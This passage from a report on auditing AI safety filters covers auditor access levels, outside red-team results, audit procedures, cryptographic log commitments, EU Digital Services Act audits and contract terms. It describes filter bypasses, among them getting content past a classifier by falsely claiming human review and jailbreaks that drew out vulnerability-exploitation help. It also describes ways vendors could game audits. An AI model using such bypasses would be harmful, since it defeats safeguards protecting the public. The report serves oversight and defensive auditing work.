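Readers can redo the arithmetic in a report like the one above, but they have to take the vendor's word that 1,200 of the 2,000 sampled blocks were wrong, that the sample was random and that the log was complete. An outside auditor with enough access can check these claims. So far, most outside testers have looked for ways to get past filters, and nobody outside a vendor appears to have published a false positive rate for a vendor-imposed filter on real traffic.

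### What each level of access can establish

| Access | Wrong blocks | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface only | Rate on the auditor's own harmless test set | Almost nothing, because sending forbidden requests can get the account suspended |
| Research account exempt from penalties | The same rate, undistorted by account-level checks | Catch rate on a secret set of forbidden requests, and the effort needed to evade the filter |
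| Scores for the auditor's own requests | Test-set rate at any threshold | Test-set catch rate at any threshold |
| Supervised access to sampled traffic | Rate on customers' real requests | Rate on customers' real requests, if the sample is large enough |

An auditor with only the public interface can do little more than the tester who sent 120 exam questions to Fable 5. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that ordinary rate limits may keep the test too small to give a statistically significant result. A research account solves that problem and lets the auditor test for misses. The account has to use the same filter that customers get, or the auditor will be testing a more lenient one.

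Scores would let an auditor measure what a safety margin achieves. Suppose the auditor sends 1,000 harmless and 1,000 forbidden requests, and the filter blocks 60 of the harmless ones and 950 of the forbidden ones. From the scores, the auditor finds that a slightly higher threshold would have blocked 20 harmless requests and 947 forbidden ones. On this test set, the margin blocks three more forbidden requests but also 40 more harmless ones, and the vendor would have to justify that trade-off.

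Giving auditors access to the scores is also risky. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who can examine safety classifiers learn about weaknesses that attackers could exploit if the information leaked. They suggest precautions used in other industries, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically and rooms where auditors read documents on site.

Only the last level gives error rates for real traffic, because the auditor chooses the requests at the other levels. The reviewers would work on the vendor's premises or on monitored devices, and the vendor would first remove names and other personal details from the sample. The auditor can't sample traffic from customers with zero data retention, so the auditor should report what share of traffic comes from them.

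*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of whole AI companies. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks or months, costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000 and relies heavily on the company's own statements, though the auditor can switch the safety classifiers on and off. An audit at the next level costs $1 million or more, and the auditors verify that the systems they test are the ones the company has deployed. The typical access listed for these two levels doesn't include samples of customers' requests, so anyone who wants error rates for real use would have to ask for those samples separately.

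An audit of one filter could be much cheaper. If two experts each labeled the 2,000 blocks and 4,000 near-threshold passes in the template, at two minutes per request, they would need 400 hours in total. At $150 an hour, their work would cost $60,000. Secure access and screening the other passes with an AI labeler would cost extra.

### What outside testers have published

Government institutes have had the deepest access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and UK AISI. Anthropic gave them prototypes of its filters, models with and without protection, design documents and direct access to classifier scores. The testers found several weaknesses. In one early version, they could get content past the classifier by falsely stating that a human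 had already reviewed it. Another attack led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards because a patch would have fixed only that technique. The article doesn't give a miss rate or a false positive rate.

In June 2026, UK AISI tested the launch version of Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, and Anthropic published the institute's interim findings in the model's system card. Within a few hours, the testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but not to complete long tasks reliably. UK AISI warned against using these times to compare the filter's strength with that of other filters, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

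Much less is public about CAISI's tests of the filter before and after the June retraining. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong", but doesn't say how many attacks they tried or how many succeeded. Governments can publish such results themselves. In 2024, NIST published the results of tests that UK AISI and CAISI's predecessor ran jointly on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including a test of how well its safeguards worked.

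Anthropic also pays outsiders to attack its filters. In the public competition behind the figure of about 1,000 hours, participants attacked Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. Opus 4.8 was fitted with the same classifier as Fable 5 and a similar but not identical probe. Participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one task. A private competition on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

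These results look far better for the filter than UK AISI's, probably in part because the competitors had less access. They couldn't use the API, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic lists both limits as reasons for caution. An audit report should therefore describe the testers' access as precisely as their results.

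For Fable 5.1, the testing firm Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. According to Anthropic, the attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. By the rule of three, no successes on 100 harmful questions is consistent with a success rate of up to 3% for that attacker on similar questions.

All these testers were looking for misses. The bug bounties that Anthropic runs through the reporting platform HackerOne also reward people for finding weaknesses. A vendor could also pay for well-documented groups of wrong blocks, which would uncover faulty rules but, like appeals, wouldn't show how common the errors are. Outside figures for wrong blocks come from fixed test sets, such as the benchmarks that Artificial Analysis ran. The first outside false positive rate on real traffic could easily come from a large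 deployer, which already has the requests and can review its own blocks.

Access also depends on the vendor's consent. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 but has looser safeguards. Two months earlier, Anthropic had promised to give the US government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

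### The steps of an audit

An audit of both error rates could go like this:

1. **Fix the rules.** The auditor and vendor write down the standard, the period, the sample sizes and any target before either sees a result. Otherwise the auditor could keep sampling until the rate looked good, or the vendor could argue afterwards that the awkward cases didn't count.
2. **Freeze the evidence.** The vendor commits to a filter version and a complete log, in a way that lets the auditor detect later changes.
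3. **Draw the sample.** The auditor picks the requests with random numbers that the vendor could neither choose nor predict.
4. **Check the production filter.** The auditor sends the same 500 requests through the audit system and through ordinary customer accounts that the vendor's engineers can't identify. If the two filters disagreed on 1% of such requests, the auditor would see at least one difference 99% of the time.
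5. **Review blind.** Reviewers label each request before they see the filter's decision, its score or the vendor's own label.
6. **Report the uncertainty.** The auditor publishes the counts, the intervals, the reviewers' agreement and the number of undecidable cases.
7. **Let the vendor respond.** The vendor can correct factual errors and ask for a delay in publishing details that would help people evade the filter. It can't delay the error rates.

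Step 4 matters because small changes can make an audit misleading. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift" and give a relaxed filter threshold and a replaced safety classifier as examples. A few differences in step 4 may have harmless causes, such as scores that vary slightly near the threshold, so the auditor should repeat the requests that got different decisions.

Audits also go out of date. Fable 5 launched on June 9, was suspended, and returned on July 1 with a retrained cybersecurity filter. An audit of the launch filter would then have described a filter that customers no longer used. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the key assumptions behind them no longer hold. The auditor could test each new version of a filter on unused questions from the secret test set and repeat the full review of traffic once a year.

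The delay in step 7 needs a limit. Software researchers commonly give a company a fixed period to fix a vulnerability before they publish it, and AISI has examined how far the same approach could work for AI safeguards. Ninety days would usually be enough to retrain a filter. Until then, the report could state that the auditor found a serious weakness in the cybersecurity filter without describing it.

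### Committing to a filter and a log

The vendor can freeze the evidence in step 2 by publishing a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from a file and a secret random number. The string reveals nothing about the file, and the vendor can't feasibly find a different file that matches it. When the vendor later shows the auditor the file and the random number, the auditor repeats the calculation and checks that the result matches the published string.

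The file should contain everything that affects a decision, including the classifiers, thresholds and rules for combining scores. For a filter like Fable 5's, it should also contain the main model, because the probe reads numbers from inside that model. Attaching the same classifier to a different model produces a different filter, as in the public competition.

The usual structure for revealing single entries from a log of 400 million requests is a Merkle tree, which *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses for a related purpose. The vendor calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each entry, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and so on until one remains, which it publishes. To prove that an entry was in the log, the vendor shows the entry and one neighboring hash from each level. For 400 million entries, the proof needs 29 hashes, or about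 one kilobyte.

The vendor might publish the final hash on October 5 and agree to let a public lottery draw on October 6 determine the sample. By the time of the draw, the vendor can't replace an embarrassing entry, and neither side can influence which entries are selected.

It is essential that the vendor commit to a model before it learns the audit data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) studies audits in which a company proves cryptographically that its hidden model has some property, such as high accuracy. If the company knows the audit data before it commits to a model, it can design its training data so that the model does well on the audit and badly elsewhere. In one experiment, a model passed with over 99% accuracy but scored below 30% on fresh data from the same source. The cryptography worked as intended, since the company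 did deploy the model that passed. Six of the nine published audit methods examined in the paper were at least partly vulnerable.

A vendor could make a filter's error rates look lower than they are by training it on the auditor's test requests. The vendor should therefore finalize the filter before the audit, and the auditor should test it with requests the vendor has never seen.

A commitment doesn't prove that the log is complete. If the vendor left out 1% of requests at random, and deployers looked up 300 random requests of their own, they would find at least one missing 95% of the time. But if the vendor left out only the 20,000 misses in the template's example, or 0.005% of the log, 300 checks would find a missing request less than 2% of the time. Deployers would need about 60,000 checks for a 95% chance. Software could do that easily, but people who send forbidden requests from their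 own accounts are unlikely to check whether the vendor logged them. However, the vendor can only leave out misses it has already found.

Nor does a commitment prove that the committed filter made the decisions in the log. The auditor can test this by running the sampled requests through the committed filter again, and deployers can confirm that the logged decisions match what they received. Researchers are also working on stronger proofs for AI models in general:

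- In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a commitment to its model and attaches another to each answer. The auditor poses as an ordinary user, reveals its identity only after it has the answers, and then demands proof that they came from the promised model.
- *Attestable Audits* (2025) runs the test inside secure hardware, which checks the model's hash and releases only one overall result. The method works only with smaller or compressed models.

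*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) considers it impractical to run large models entirely inside such hardware, because its memory is limited and the models would run more slowly. A separate classifier might fit, but a probe that depends on the main model would be harder to include. For now, a filter auditor's best options are probably reruns and undercover test accounts.

Finally, cryptography doesn't ensure that the reviewers labeled the requests correctly, and careless labeling makes the error rates wrong even if the log is perfectly secure.

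### Audits and researcher access under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act already requires yearly outside audits of very large platforms and search engines. Under Article 37, the company pays for the audit and must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. The company then has a month to explain how it will carry out any recommendations, or why it won't.

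The audits cover the duty to publish accuracy figures for automated moderation. A positive opinion on that duty means only that the platform reported what the law requires, and its systems may still make many mistakes. An auditor of Snapchat's figures for late 2025, for example, should ask why its accuracy, precision and recall seem inconsistent. To check whether the figures are right, the auditor would also have to relabel a sample, as in the steps above.

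The main objection to this system is that each platform chooses and pays its own auditor. The Act bars auditors that have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, bans fees that depend on the result, and requires an auditor to step aside after ten years in a row. But an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason not to upset the platform. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and at their third level, somebody other than the audited company has to pay. For a filter audit, deployers could share the cost, with a thousand of them paying $300 each for a $300,000 audit.

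The Act's rule on sensitive findings would suit AI filters. A platform can remove details from its public audit report if they would expose confidential information or create serious security weaknesses, but it must give regulators the full version and its reasons for each removal. A similar rule could require an AI vendor to give a government institute its reasons for withholding a finding.

Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data from platforms to study risks to society. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. They apply through a national regulator, so the platform doesn't choose who gets access. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must propose another way to provide the data.

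A legal right to data doesn't guarantee easy access to it. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it burdensome for researchers to get even public data, often leaving them with partial or unreliable results. For AI filters, the regulator should therefore also specify the sample's format and set a deadline for providing it.

### Contract terms a deployer can ask for

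No law gives a deployer the right to audit a vendor's filter, so it has to negotiate one. These are the most useful terms:

| Term | What the contract should say |
|---|---|
| Permission to test | Named accounts may send an agreed number of harmless and borderline requests between set dates. Forbidden requests are for a qualified auditor only. |
| Protection from penalties | Registered tests don't lead to suspensions, rerouting or charges, on the test accounts or any others. |
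| Same filter | Test accounts get the same filter and thresholds as the deployer's product. |
| Change notices | The vendor announces each filter change the same day and keeps the old version available for testing for 30 days. |
| Sampled data | The deployer or its auditor gets a random sample of blocks and passes from the deployer's own traffic. |
| Secrecy | The vendor doesn't train any model or filter on the test requests, and deletes them on a set date. |
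| Publication | The vendor has 15 working days to correct facts. It may delay details that would aid evasion, but not the error rates. |

The contract should state precisely how it protects testing from penalties. OpenAI can't currently unblock an individual user identifier, so the contract should require separate identifiers for tests and name someone at the vendor who can quickly reverse an automatic suspension. Brundage and colleagues also want governments and developers to create "safe harbors" to protect good-faith auditors who follow established practices.

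An auditor should find out which data retention rule applies before it sends a secret test set. Anthropic says that outside evaluators use zero data retention "when eligible", but its 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 overrode such arrangements for businesses.

Large customers have the best chance of getting all of this. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, which could also benefit other users of the same filter. A small deployer could start by asking for change notices and permission to run harmless tests, since these take the vendor little effort. It could also ask for a copy of a yearly audit that covers similar customers, instead of its own right to sampled data. Anthropic already has outside parties review its risk reports, and it could add its filters' error rates to that review.
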